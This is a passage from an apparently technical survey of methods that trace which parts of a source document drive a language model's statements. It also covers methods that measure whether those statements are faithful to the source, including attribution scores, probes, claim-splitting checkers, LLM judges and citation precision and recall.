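CAGE's normalization makes it harder to tell misreadings from inventions. It divides the raw scores by their total so that the influences always add up to 1. Even if the raw scores are tiny because the model produced a statement mostly from training, the prompt is credited with the whole statement. A checker should look at the raw scores first to see whether the context mattered at all, and use CAGE only to find out which part of it did. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which hides any sentence that made the error less likely, such as the one with the correct dose.

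### A number of model calls that doesn't grow with the document

AttriBoT's shortcuts work well in tests, but their accuracy isn't guaranteed. In November 2026, Liaw and colleagues proposed a method that estimates every leave-one-out value to a chosen accuracy, using a number of model calls that doesn't depend on the length of the context.

One method treats the removal of a source as gradual. Each source i gets a weight wᵢ from 0, where the model reads it normally, to 1, where the attention layers ignore it completely. The log-probability of the statement is then a smooth function φ of all the weights, and its Taylor expansion describes how φ changes as the weights increase. The first-order terms give how fast φ changes as each weight starts to rise from 0, and the higher-order terms correct for curvature and for interactions between sources.

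One gradient calculation gives all the first-order terms exactly. There are too many higher-order terms to compute, so the method estimates the ones it needs by fading all the sources together in random proportions, a technique called sketching. It also directly measures the sources whose estimates are least certain.

The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. It says that the size of the Taylor coefficients of order r must satisfy

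‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for every B > 0

where α(B) must not grow with the length of the context. In words, complicated interactions must fade quickly as their order rises. If this holds, then with a probability of 99% every estimate has an error of at most a constant times ε, after a number of calls proportional to

√log(1/ε) / ε

Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of calls. Doubling the document's length doesn't change the number of calls, but each one takes longer. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method using the same kind of call can do fundamentally better. Each call requires gradients and higher derivatives, so it takes more computation than an ordinary run and needs full access to the model.

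There is little evidence so far that real models are stable. The experiment used one question, twelve short passages and Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. One passage contained the answer, so the researchers measured its effect directly and left it out of the sketch. The estimated coefficients for the other eleven shrank over the four orders the researchers examined. They acknowledge that plain leave-one-out may be faster with so few passages. The guarantee also covers only leave-one-out values, so two sentences with the same information would both score low even if the estimates were accurate.

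### How the methods compare

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, from July 2026, compares ContextCite with three of these methods on the same models and data. Each cell gives the top-1 log-probability drop, followed by the linear datamodeling score. Higher is better for both.

| Model | Method | TyDi QA | HotpotQA | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ContextCite | 64.2 / 0.97 | 41.7 / 0.87 | 52.8 / 0.94 |
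| | AttriBoT | 38.9 / 0.88 | 23.3 / 0.76 | 52.5 / 0.85 |
| | TracLLM | 17.3 / 0.64 | 22.3 / 0.71 | 42.8 / 0.82 |
| | TokenShapley | 11.2 / 0.39 | 0.9 / 0.12 | 6.8 / 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | ContextCite | 61.7 / 0.96 | 45.2 / 0.87 | 51.9 / 0.94 |
| | AttriBoT | 99.8 / 0.94 | 92.2 / 0.85 | 104.9 / 0.87 |
| | TracLLM | 50.2 / 0.76 | 88.7 / 0.81 | 87.2 / 0.74 |
| | TokenShapley | 49.8 / 0.56 | 3.5 / 0.12 | 13.0 / 0.31 |
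| Qwen3-32B | ContextCite | 40.9 / 0.90 | 26.5 / 0.77 | 55.9 / 0.85 |
| | AttriBoT | 41.1 / 0.88 | 27.0 / 0.75 | 64.0 / 0.84 |
| | TracLLM | 19.6 / 0.67 | 25.8 / 0.73 | 49.1 / 0.71 |
| | TokenShapley | 6.5 / 0.46 | 1.2 / 0.11 | 14.5 / 0.33 |

ContextCite has the best linear datamodeling score in all nine combinations. AttriBoT has the largest top-1 drop on both Qwen models, and ContextCite has the largest on Llama-3-8B. The top-1 drop is the more informative test for finding the sentence behind a misreading, so AttriBoT looks at least as good as ContextCite for that purpose on the newer models.

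The results for Llama-3-8B call for some caution. No method can beat exact leave-one-out on the top-1 test, yet AttriBoT, which approximates it, has a drop of only 38.9 on TyDi QA, against 64.2 for ContextCite. Either AttriBoT's approximations or the way the researchers ran it must have made its drop much smaller.

According to the paper, the tests also favor methods that resemble them. The top-1 drop favors leave-one-out, and the linear datamodeling score favors ContextCite. TokenShapley removes nothing from the model's input and does badly on both. TracLLM is at a disadvantage on the linear datamodeling score for a different reason. That test counts the scores of all sentences, but TracLLM stops examining a group of sentences once it discards the group, so many sentences keep only a rough group score. When the same researchers judged methods by whether the top-ranked passages led to correct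 answers, TracLLM did best in most settings.

The comparison doesn't include AT2, CAGE or sketching, and the published tests of these methods don't measure how often they find the sentence that caused a misreading. The table below summarizes what each method requires and where it seems most useful.

| Method | What it computes | Access needed | Cost | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
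| Leave-one-out | Drop in log-probability when one source is missing | Token probabilities | One run per source, plus one | Short documents | Misses repeated information |
| AttriBoT | Fast approximation of leave-one-out | Token probabilities, from the model or a smaller relative | Up to 300 times less than leave-one-out | Large models and frequent checks | A proxy may not share the error |
| TracLLM | Highest of several scores for ever smaller groups | Token probabilities, or only text in one version | Minutes per answer in tests on long documents | Long documents and passages that act together | Rough scores for discarded passages |
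| TokenShapley | Each context token's share in a vote among similar hidden states | Hidden states | No shortened contexts; grows with the square of the number of tokens | Names and numbers | Credits only identical tokens |
| AT2 | Attention, weighted by learned trust in each head | Attention weights | About 64,000 runs once, then less than one run per answer | Many answers from one model | High initial cost |
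| CAGE | Influence passed along through earlier generated text | Whatever the underlying method needs | The underlying method, applied to every generated sentence | Errors in a reasoning step | Always gives the prompt full credit |
| Sketching | Leave-one-out values with an error guarantee | Full access, including gradients | Number of calls independent of document length | Very long documents, if stability holds | Almost untested |

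## When do attribution scores mislead?

Attribution scores determine a statement's row in the diagnosis table, which indicates whether the context caused the statement. A misleading score can therefore produce a wrong diagnosis even when the check for support is perfect. The table shows three ways this can happen.

| What happens | Actual origin | Diagnosis from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| The model already knows what the document says | Correct reading | Supported statement that may come from in-weight knowledge |
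| Several sentences say the same thing | Misreading | Unverified statement |
| A sentence only brings up the topic | Invention | Suspected misreading |

### The model already knows the answer

A sentence can get a low attribution score even if the model used it, because the model may be able to produce the same statement when that sentence is removed. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), which also measures influence by removing information, describes what it measures as "dependence, not internal reliance".

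This failure mostly affects statements that the document supports. A model that misreads the document would rarely make the same claim without it, although it could if the claim matched a popular misconception.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller studied the problem by changing what a model knows. They paired each of 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions with six passages, three from texts they used to fine-tune the model (train it further) and three from texts they held back. They ran ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley on the model before and after fine-tuning.

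Fine-tuning raised accuracy without any passages from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B. Attribution scores fell for the three methods that measure changes in log-probability, but barely changed for TokenShapley, which computes its scores from hidden states.

The researchers also compared how each method ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning:

consistency = Σ 0.5ᵈ · Aᵈ, summed over depths d = 1, 2, 3 and so on

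Here Aᵈ is the share of the top d passages that the two rankings have in common. The score gives the top passage the most weight, and identical rankings score about 1. The four methods scored between 0.34 and 0.56 across three models. Two random orders of six passages would score about 0.32 on average, so TracLLM, at 0.34 to 0.37, was hardly more consistent than chance.

Some of this inconsistency may be unrelated to the new knowledge, since any further training could reorder passages with similar scores. The study reports no comparison with a model fine-tuned on unrelated text.

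A second test measured whether the scores could separate the passages used in fine-tuning from the others. It used only questions that the model could answer without passages after fine-tuning but not before. The best method labeled 52% of the passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

But even a score that perfectly measured how much each passage changed the answer could fail this test. The fine-tuned model can now answer these questions without any passage, so removing an unfamiliar passage may have as little effect as removing a familiar one. The result shows that attribution scores can't be used to tell whether a passage was in the training data, but not that they are wrong about which passages changed the answer.

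Fine-tuning is also an imperfect substitute for pretraining, the much larger first stage in which a model learns most of its facts. Trinh and colleagues chose it because developers rarely disclose their training data. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Pretraining changes all the weights and often presents a fact in many different wordings, so a model may recall facts learned in pretraining differently. Before any fine-tuning, the models also scored much higher than the 25% expected from guessing, so they probably knew some of what the "unseen" passages said.

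Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, avoided fine-tuning by using facts that models might already know. They replaced a number, usually a year, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the new number, and from memory if it gave the original. Six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters gave the original number in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases where they gave one of the two.

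ContextCite's scores didn't separate the two groups on the one model tested, Qwen2.5-7B. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random pair (one from each group) in the right order, was 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. Only 35 answers came from memory, so the plausible range was 0.41 to 0.61, and a weak signal is still possible.

A model that can recall a fact often still takes it from the document, so rerunning the question without the document doesn't settle which source it used. In the same experiment, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages in 220 cases, but it followed the edited passages in 191 of them (87%). The rerun is more informative when the model can't produce the statement without the document. Only six of the 205 such cases counted as answers from memory.

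### The document repeats itself

Suppose the leaflet gives the dose for kidney patients twice, once in the main text and once in a summary. The model tells a healthy adult to take one tablet every two days, and either sentence is enough to cause this error. Let the log-odds of the wrong answer be −3 with neither sentence and 2 with one or both. (These numbers are invented.)

When two sentences in the context each state the dose, leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, because the model can still get the same answer from one when the other is removed. A reader of these scores would wrongly conclude that the model invented the dose.

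Random ablation does better because it sometimes removes both sentences. If we fit a linear formula to the four possible contexts and ignore the LASSO penalty, each sentence gets a weight of 2.5 and the intercept is −1.75.

| Sentences in the context | Actual log-odds | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | −1.75 |
| Main text only | 2 | 0.75 |
| Summary only | 2 | 0.75 |
| Both | 2 | 3.25 |

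Both sentences now have clearly positive scores, so the reader can find the misreading. The formula also correctly predicts that removing both lowers the log-odds by 5. But it predicts that removing just one lowers them by 2.5, when the real effect is zero.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected that repeated information might break the linear assumption. Testing the formula on held-out ablations can reveal this, depending on how the predictions are compared with the actual results. In this example, the linear datamodeling score is a fairly high 0.82 because the predictions are in roughly the right order, but the predicted log-odds differ from the actual ones by 1.25 in every row.

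More copies make the problem worse. A copy affects the answer only when all the others are missing, so with k copies, each gets a weight of 5 / 2ᵏ⁻¹. Five copies would get about 0.31 each. A run of 32 random ablations also has a 36% chance of never removing all five together, and then they would all score about zero.

Repetition is common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables, taken from benchmarks that mark where the evidence is. In their main test sample, 19.5% of the questions depended on a fact that also appeared elsewhere in the document. An independent review suggested the true share was about a third. Among questions on financial reports, it was 14 out of 26.

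The researchers then hid the marked location from four models while leaving a copy visible. Between 76% and 94% of previously correct answers stayed correct. When the researchers hid every copy they knew of, only 20% to 53% stayed correct.

They also ran ContextCite on one of the models, Qwen3-4B. When a fact had copies, the marked passage scored about a third as much as one with a unique fact. Its average rank was 13.0 instead of 2.7, so a reader who checked only the top few passages would often miss it. All the copies together scored about as much as one unique passage, which suggests that ContextCite divided the credit among them.

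These experiments used correct answers, but a repeated sentence should conceal a misreading in the same way. The natural remedy is to hide all the copies together. Yuan and colleagues had a model find the copies, and hiding those it found closed 78% of the gap between hiding only the marked location and hiding every known copy.

Removing a whole group still doesn't show which copy the model used. This makes little difference if the copies are identical, but it matters if, for example, the summary says "one tablet every two days" without mentioning kidney disease. The model's answer could then be a misreading of the main text or an accurate repetition of a badly written line in the summary.

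Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the text around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the sentence about Charlie, "He" means John. If a leaflet said "Some patients have kidney disease. They should take one tablet every two days", removing the first sentence would make the lower dose seem to apply to everyone. The second sentence could then get a high score partly because some of the shortened leaflets give the wrong advice. Treating the two sentences as one source avoids this.

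### A sentence only brings up the topic

The opposite mistake is to treat an invention as a misreading. Suppose the leaflet says "Ask your doctor how long to take the tablets" and the model tells the user to stop after six weeks. Removing that sentence from the leaflet might make the model's statement much less probable, because nothing else in the leaflet is about how long to take the tablets. The sentence would then score high, even though it contains no figure the model could have misread.

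Models can respond to a text in ways that have little to do with its meaning. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) showed that GPT-2 XL and four Llama models gave higher probability to words that had appeared in the prompt, even when those words were irrelevant or random, an effect called contextual entrainment.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect for whole sentences. In one test, the prompt contained an opinion on one subject, followed by a question about another. The opinion made the opposite opinion more probable. For example, an objection to having immigrants as neighbors could raise the probability of a statement welcoming them. The average log-probability per token of these opposite opinions rose by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in the smallest models of four families and by 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest.

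An increase of 0.8 to 1.0 in log-probability per token makes each token about 2.2 to 2.7 times as probable. Over a 20-token statement, this adds 16 to 20 to the log-probability, which is as large as many attribution scores that look decisive. Liu and Chu compared a prompt containing a single opinion with one containing none. The effect of one sentence in a long document is probably much smaller, because the other sentences also indicate the topic.

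A high attribution score on an unsupported statement is evidence of a misreading, but not proof. The evidence is stronger if the high-scoring sentence and the answer share an unusual detail, such as "every two days", than if they share only a subject.

### Editing the source instead of removing it

Removing a sentence takes away both its topic and its content. Editing it to change only the content lets us tell the two effects apart.

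In the cactus example, the article recommends letting the soil dry out between thorough waterings during the growing season, but the model gave this advice for winter. A checker could swap the two seasons throughout the article, or replace the growing-season advice with something unusual, such as watering every nine days, and then ask the model again.

| Edit | New advice for winter | Most likely explanation |
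|---|---|---|
| Swap the seasons | It changes to little or no water | The model uses the article's advice but attaches it to the wrong season |
| Swap the seasons | It stays the same | Unclear, because the edited article now supports this advice |
| Replace the growing-season advice | "Water every nine days" | The model takes its advice from that sentence and misreads the season |
| Replace the growing-season advice | It stays the same | The advice comes from training or another passage, and the sentence mostly brings up the topic |

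It is best to repeat each version several times, since a model may change its answer for no clear reason.

Abbas and colleagues ran a large-scale version of this test by substituting numbers in passages. They changed values but not conditions, so their test doesn't measure misreadings, though it shows how an incomplete edit can skew the results. At first, they changed the text of each passage but not its title. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might say 2029 in the text, so a model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title instead of remembering it. Fixing this roughly halved the share of answers that appeared to come from memory. For the cactus article, a checker would likewise have to change every mention of the seasons, including headings.

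The size of the edit also affects the result. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original year in 4.6% of cases when the new year was 2 to 5 years away, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Implausible edits seem to make the model rely more on its memory, so the result is weaker evidence of how it used the original document.

Models can also flag an edited source as wrong. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answers gave both years and disputed the source, while the smaller Qwen models' answers almost never did. If this trend continues, current models will often flag careless edits. Small, plausible edits are less likely to be flagged, and private or invented documents should cause fewer problems because the model didn't learn their contents in training.

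### Looking inside the model

Brink and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on models' internal activations. These probes don't need an edited document, so they may avoid some of these problems.

To train the probes, the researchers needed examples in which they knew whether the model had used its memory or the passage. They first tested whether each model could recall names from Wikipedia passages. If a model could recall a name, they deleted it from the passage, so the model had to complete a sentence with the name from memory. Otherwise, they left the name in the passage for the model to find.

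The main probe applies a linear classifier to a weighted average of the activations from all layers. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it reached a macro-F1 (the accuracy measure F1 averaged over the two classes, where 1 is perfect) of 0.91 to 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording alone helped predict the class, but much less accurately than the activations did.

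The probe was also at least 92% accurate on two other sets of questions. But one set always included a passage with the answer and the other never included a passage, so a classifier could have scored well just by detecting whether a passage was present. To rule this out, the researchers added irrelevant passages to questions that a model could answer from memory. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory.

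A harder test used decoys, which were unrelated passages that contained the correct answer word for word, although the model should still have been answering from memory. On Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 72.4%. A small neural network, which had done slightly better than the linear probe on the original data, fell to 54.1%. Both classifiers had apparently learned to treat matching words as a sign that the model had used the context, and the neural network relied on this more heavily. The researchers didn't verify that every decoy passage was irrelevant, so some of these errors may not be real.

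Probing is most useful when the model already knows a fact that the document states, which is where removal is weakest. In these cases, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. In a different test, Qwen2.5-7B followed an edited passage in 87% of cases despite knowing the original number. The similarity may be a coincidence, but both results suggest that models usually take a fact from the document when they could have recalled it.

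Models made errors more often when the probe indicated that they had used the wrong source, but this correlation doesn't show that using the wrong source caused the errors. Difficult questions may make both more likely.

Abbas and colleagues are skeptical of detectors that examine a model while the document is present. In their tests, the probability of the disputed number in that setting was almost useless for telling memory from context. But they examined only output probabilities, and they acknowledge that hidden states could hold information that output probabilities lack, so their results don't contradict those from probing.

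Using a probe to check for misreadings requires access to the model's activations, and each model needs its own probe. Probes work best on short factual answers that contain a clear name. A probe can only label an answer as coming from context or memory, so it has no category for invented answers and can't identify which sentence in the context the model used.

The probe may be most useful for checking low attribution scores. If every sentence scores low but the probe indicates that the model used the context, the next step would be to look for repeated information and remove all the copies together.

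## How is faithfulness to a source document measured?

Tracing shows whether the context caused a statement. Faithfulness measures test whether the context supports the statement, which a checker also needs to know to diagnose a misreading. Most of these measures automate a test that people first applied by hand.

### The human standard

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) calls a statement "attributable to identified sources" if a typical reader would accept it with the words "according to the source" in front. For example, a reader would accept "According to the leaflet, patients with kidney disease should take one tablet every two days." The test doesn't depend on whether the leaflet is right, so it measures faithfulness and not factuality.

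The test needs a statement that makes sense by itself. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers, "He was 25 years old." Nobody can check this against a source without knowing who "he" is and what time the answer refers to. The annotator has to check the full meaning, that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. A passage with his date of birth and the album's release date supports that.

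This step matters a great deal when a model confuses conditions. The model was answering a healthy adult, so the full statement behind "Take one tablet every two days" is "A healthy adult should take one tablet every two days." That statement is false when "according to the leaflet" is added to it. Without this step, the answer would seem to pass, because its words are in the leaflet.

Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge each answer in two stages. Annotators first saw the answer and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and judged whether they could understand everything in the answer. The researchers hid the source because people tend to be lenient about a vague answer when the source lets them fill in what is missing. The annotators then saw the source and judged whether it supported every piece of information in the answer. The instructions told them to reject an answer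 that was misleadingly worded, left out important context or changed even a slight detail. Five people judged each example, and the majority decided.

Careful readers can still disagree about whether a source supports an answer. Suppose a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a model answers that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a strict annotator might reject the answer because a reader has to know already that these three films make up the trilogy.

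### Splitting an answer into claims

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, turned a similar test into an automatic score. A language model first receives the question and the answer, and rewrites each sentence of the answer as one or more short claims. It then receives the context and the claims, and decides for each claim whether the context supports it. The score is

faithfulness = number of supported claims / number of all claims

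Suppose the medicine leaflet contains the two sentences about doses and four others on missed tablets, alcohol, storage and rashes. A healthy adult asks how to take the tablets, and the model's answer contains five claims.

| Claim | Does the leaflet support it? |
|---|---|
| A healthy adult should take one tablet every two days. | No |
| Missing a tablet does no harm. | Yes |
| Avoid alcohol while taking the tablets. | Yes |
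| Store the tablets below 25 °C. | Yes |
| See a doctor if you get a rash. | Yes |

The answer gets a fairly high score of 4/5, or 0.8, even though the wrong claim is the one the user asked about and will probably act on. The score would be the same if the only error were the storage temperature, or if the model had read the dose correctly but invented a six-week limit. Adding five more correct claims would raise the score to 0.9 without correcting the dose.

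Under the stricter rule that Rashkin and colleagues used, a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer. People don't always follow this rule when they label a whole text. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five open models judge every sentence in four collections of summaries that people had already labeled as faithful or unfaithful. They combined each model's verdicts on a summary by averaging them and by applying the strict rule, then compared both results with the human labels. The human labels correlated better with the average for all five models on two of the collections, and for three of the five on the other two.

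Errors by the models could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm fails a summary under the strict rule but only slightly lowers the average. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimated that the models' error rates were too low to explain the result. They also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had labeled faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful. A human label of "faithful" may therefore mean only that most of a summary is right, and an automatic measure can agree well with such labels without being strict.

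Another option is to report separate scores instead of a single average. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) labels each claim in answers to geographic questions by whether it came from the supplied text and, separately, by whether it is correct. The error rate among claims from the supplied text then measures how often the model misreads that text. In the leaflet example, this rate is one in five if the model misreads the dose, and zero if it reads the dose correctly but invents a six-week limit. This method is difficult to apply because a claim's wording alone often doesn't show where the claim came from.

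### How the splitting changes the score

The model that extracts the claims can remove the condition that makes a claim wrong. In the *Ragas* prompts, the extraction step includes the user's question, but the verification step doesn't. If the extracted claim is "Take one tablet every two days", with no mention of a healthy adult, the verification step can only compare that sentence with the leaflet. It may well mark the claim as supported, which would give the answer a perfect score of 1.0.

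Researchers who grade the splitting step check for lost conditions. The guidelines in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) require a claim to preserve any conditional, temporal or causal relation in the original sentence. Models generally seem to do this step well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers and found that only one misstated the answer, while 13 needed surrounding text to make sense. But in the leaflet example, the missing condition is in the question, so a claim can match its original sentence word for word and still leave out which patient the advice was for.

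The same problem can arise with search results. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on questions about AI policy. Sometimes the search returned a passage about a different country with similar rules, and the model presented those rules as the policy of the country in the question. Checking the answer's claims against the passage would catch this error if the claims named the country, but could miss it if they didn't. The model's faithfulness scores were 0.78 before extra training and 0.80 after, while the average accuracy of the system's answers was 0.56 to 0.61. Some of that gap has other causes, such as answers that faithfully repeated an outdated document.

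Keeping every condition inside its claim also means that one wrong condition fails the whole claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives an example with two sentences, one placing France in Europe and the other putting its population in 2026 at 64.5 million, not counting the overseas departments. A method that keeps conditions attached extracts two claims. If only the year is wrong, the second claim fails and the score is 0.5, even though the population figure may be nearly right.

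TriQua instead separates the core fact from its conditions but keeps them linked. It counts the location, the population, the year and the exclusion as four units, so a claim with only the year wrong scores 0.75. The model that checks the claim also marks which part is wrong.

For the leaflet answer, TriQua could mark "healthy adult" as the error, which would show exactly what the model got wrong. But it would then count the dose itself as supported, and the answer would score 5/6, or 0.83, instead of 0.8. The higher score would be misleading, because a dose is not useful if it is stated for the wrong patient.

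### Four kinds of checker

The next step after splitting the answer is to check whether the context supports each part. Researchers have used four main approaches, and the first three date from before 2025.

**Entailment classifiers** take two texts and estimate whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Most of their training data is pairs of single sentences, so they do poorly on whole documents. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes a summary whose last sentence had no support in the document. A classifier that compared the full document with the full summary gave a 0.91 probability of entailment. Comparing every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary gave a better result.

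| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC averages the highest value for each summary sentence, which gives 0.67. The 0.04 shows which sentence lacks support.

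This procedure has two weaknesses. A claim that combines facts from two sentences may get little support from either. Because only the best match counts, a sentence that contradicts the claim has no effect on the score. If the classifier wrongly accepts the sentence on kidney disease as support for "Take one tablet every two days", the sentence with the usual dose doesn't lower the score. AlignScore, a later classifier from 2023, reduces the first problem by comparing each sentence of the answer with longer chunks of the document. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), the chunks are about 350 tokens long, and the final score is again an average of the best matches.

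**Models trained on synthetic errors.** Labeling real errors by hand is slow, so *MiniCheck* (2024) creates artificial ones. GPT-4 takes a fact and writes two sentences that support it only when combined. It then writes one document that includes both sentences and another that omits one. The first document supports the fact and the second usually doesn't. A small model trained on these pairs can learn that partial evidence isn't enough.

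A real summary in the MiniCheck paper shows why checking faithfulness is hard. It says that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree." In the original interview, the expert accepted the excuse about weather and disagreed only about labor. A checker has to consider the two problems separately to catch the error. MiniCheck is trained to do this without first splitting the sentence into claims.

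In MiniCheck's synthetic examples, a claim fails because the document lacks evidence for it. When a model misreads a condition, the evidence is in the document but applies to somebody else. The synthetic data doesn't target such errors, but MiniCheck may still learn to catch them because it also trains on an older set of entailment examples that includes contradictions.

**Claim-by-claim prompts.** *Ragas* is the best-known example. A general language model splits the answer into claims and checks each one against the source, so the method needs no special training. Es and colleagues used GPT-3.5, but developers can substitute a newer model. The approach remains in use. For instance, *ragR* (2026) makes it available in the programming language R.

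**Whole-answer judges.** A strong language model can also read the document, the request and the complete answer together, and give one verdict. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to 1,719 requests, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens. An answer fails if any claim that needs support lacks it. Because models tend to favor their own writing, the benchmark originally averaged the results of three judges from different companies. The current version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges.

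A judge given the request can detect that the dose was meant for a healthy adult without relying on an earlier step to preserve that condition. But a single verdict doesn't identify which claim was wrong unless the judge also explains the verdict.

Strict grading also rewards a model for saying as little as possible. A model asked for the main reasons a company's revenue fell could answer that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report supports this answer, but the answer is useless because it names none of the reasons. The FACTS judges therefore also check whether an answer properly addresses the request, and they fail evasive answers.

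The table shows what each approach would report for the five-claim leaflet answer if all its individual verdicts were right.

| Approach | Example | Result for the leaflet answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | SummaC | About 0.8 |
| Model trained on synthetic errors | MiniCheck | Four sentences pass and one fails |
| Claim-by-claim prompts | Ragas | 0.8 |
| Whole-answer judge | FACTS Grounding | Fail |

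### "Supported" and "not contradicted"

Some measures use a weaker definition, under which a claim passes unless the context contradicts it. Bal and Puhan (2026) show how much this can matter in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 250 biomedical questions using each of five search methods, and once more with no documents. The average faithfulness score, measured with a tool called DeepEval, was between 0.893 and 0.902 with documents and 0.978 without them.

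In Bal and Puhan's paper, the model received its highest faithfulness score when it was given no documents. They explain that DeepEval checks for claims that contradict the context, and an empty context can't contradict anything. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the same measure as testing whether the context supports every claim. Under that definition, any factual claim in the no-document answers should have failed, so a reader who saw only that description and the score would misunderstand the result.

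The problem did show up in a separate relevance score, which was 0.287 without documents and 0.658 to 0.701 with them. The researchers also prompted the model to reply that the evidence was insufficient when the documents didn't contain an answer. If they kept this instruction for the no-document test, some answers may have been refusals, which would lower relevance and leave few claims to check.

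The choice of definition affects misreadings and inventions differently.

| Statement | Passes if the context must support it? | Passes if the context must not contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy adult should take one tablet every two days. (misreading) | No | No |
| GPT-4o has 1 trillion parameters, taken from an article on GPT-4. (misreading) | No | Yes |
| Stop taking the tablets after six weeks. (invention) | No | Yes |

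The weaker definition catches the wrong dose only because the leaflet also gives the right one. It misses the error about GPT-4o because the article doesn't mention that model. A high score under this definition may therefore mean only that the context doesn't cover the subject, though a low score is still informative.

The FACTS benchmarks use both definitions, so their scores measure different things. The test for documents requires the document to support the answer, while the test for questions about images checks whether the answer contradicts the image, common knowledge or a human-written list of facts. Cheng and colleagues combine the contradiction check with a requirement that the answer cover the essential facts, so a model can't pass just by avoiding contradictions.

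### Citation precision and recall

When an answer contains citations, a checker can compare each statement with the passages it cites instead of the whole context. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures for this:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

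Under these definitions, nearly every statement about the world needs support, even an obvious one. A citation to a page that supports only part of a statement can still count toward precision. Suppose an answer says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Both citations count because the two pages together support the full sentence, though neither does alone.

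Now take an answer with three statements. The first has three citations, two of which fully support it, and the other statements have none. Recall is 1/3 and precision is 2/3. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is 0.44. A system could get high recall but very low precision by citing every page on the internet, or perfect precision but low recall by citing a single page correctly.

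Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check whether sources supported the generated text. Soon afterward, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) automated this check with an entailment classifier. The classifier couldn't recognize partial support, so its precision scores were lower than those from people. According to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), later work increasingly uses language models as judges.

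Researchers still define precision in different ways. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro checks whether each cited document supports the claims it is cited for. The prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is more lenient and accepts a passage that supports "some key points" of the statement. Suppose the model gives a healthy adult the leaflet's dose for people with kidney disease and cites the sentence it came from. This citation lowers precision under a definition that requires full support, but it could easily raise precision under the lenient one, because the sentence does contain the dose. Partial credit is particularly risky when evaluating misreadings, because a misreading often shares most of its content with the passage it came from.

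A support check also assumes that the cited page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by the systems it tested were fabricated, and warns that measures that ignore this overstate reliability. Even perfect precision and recall don't show that the cited passages caused the model to make its statements.

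### Different kinds of support

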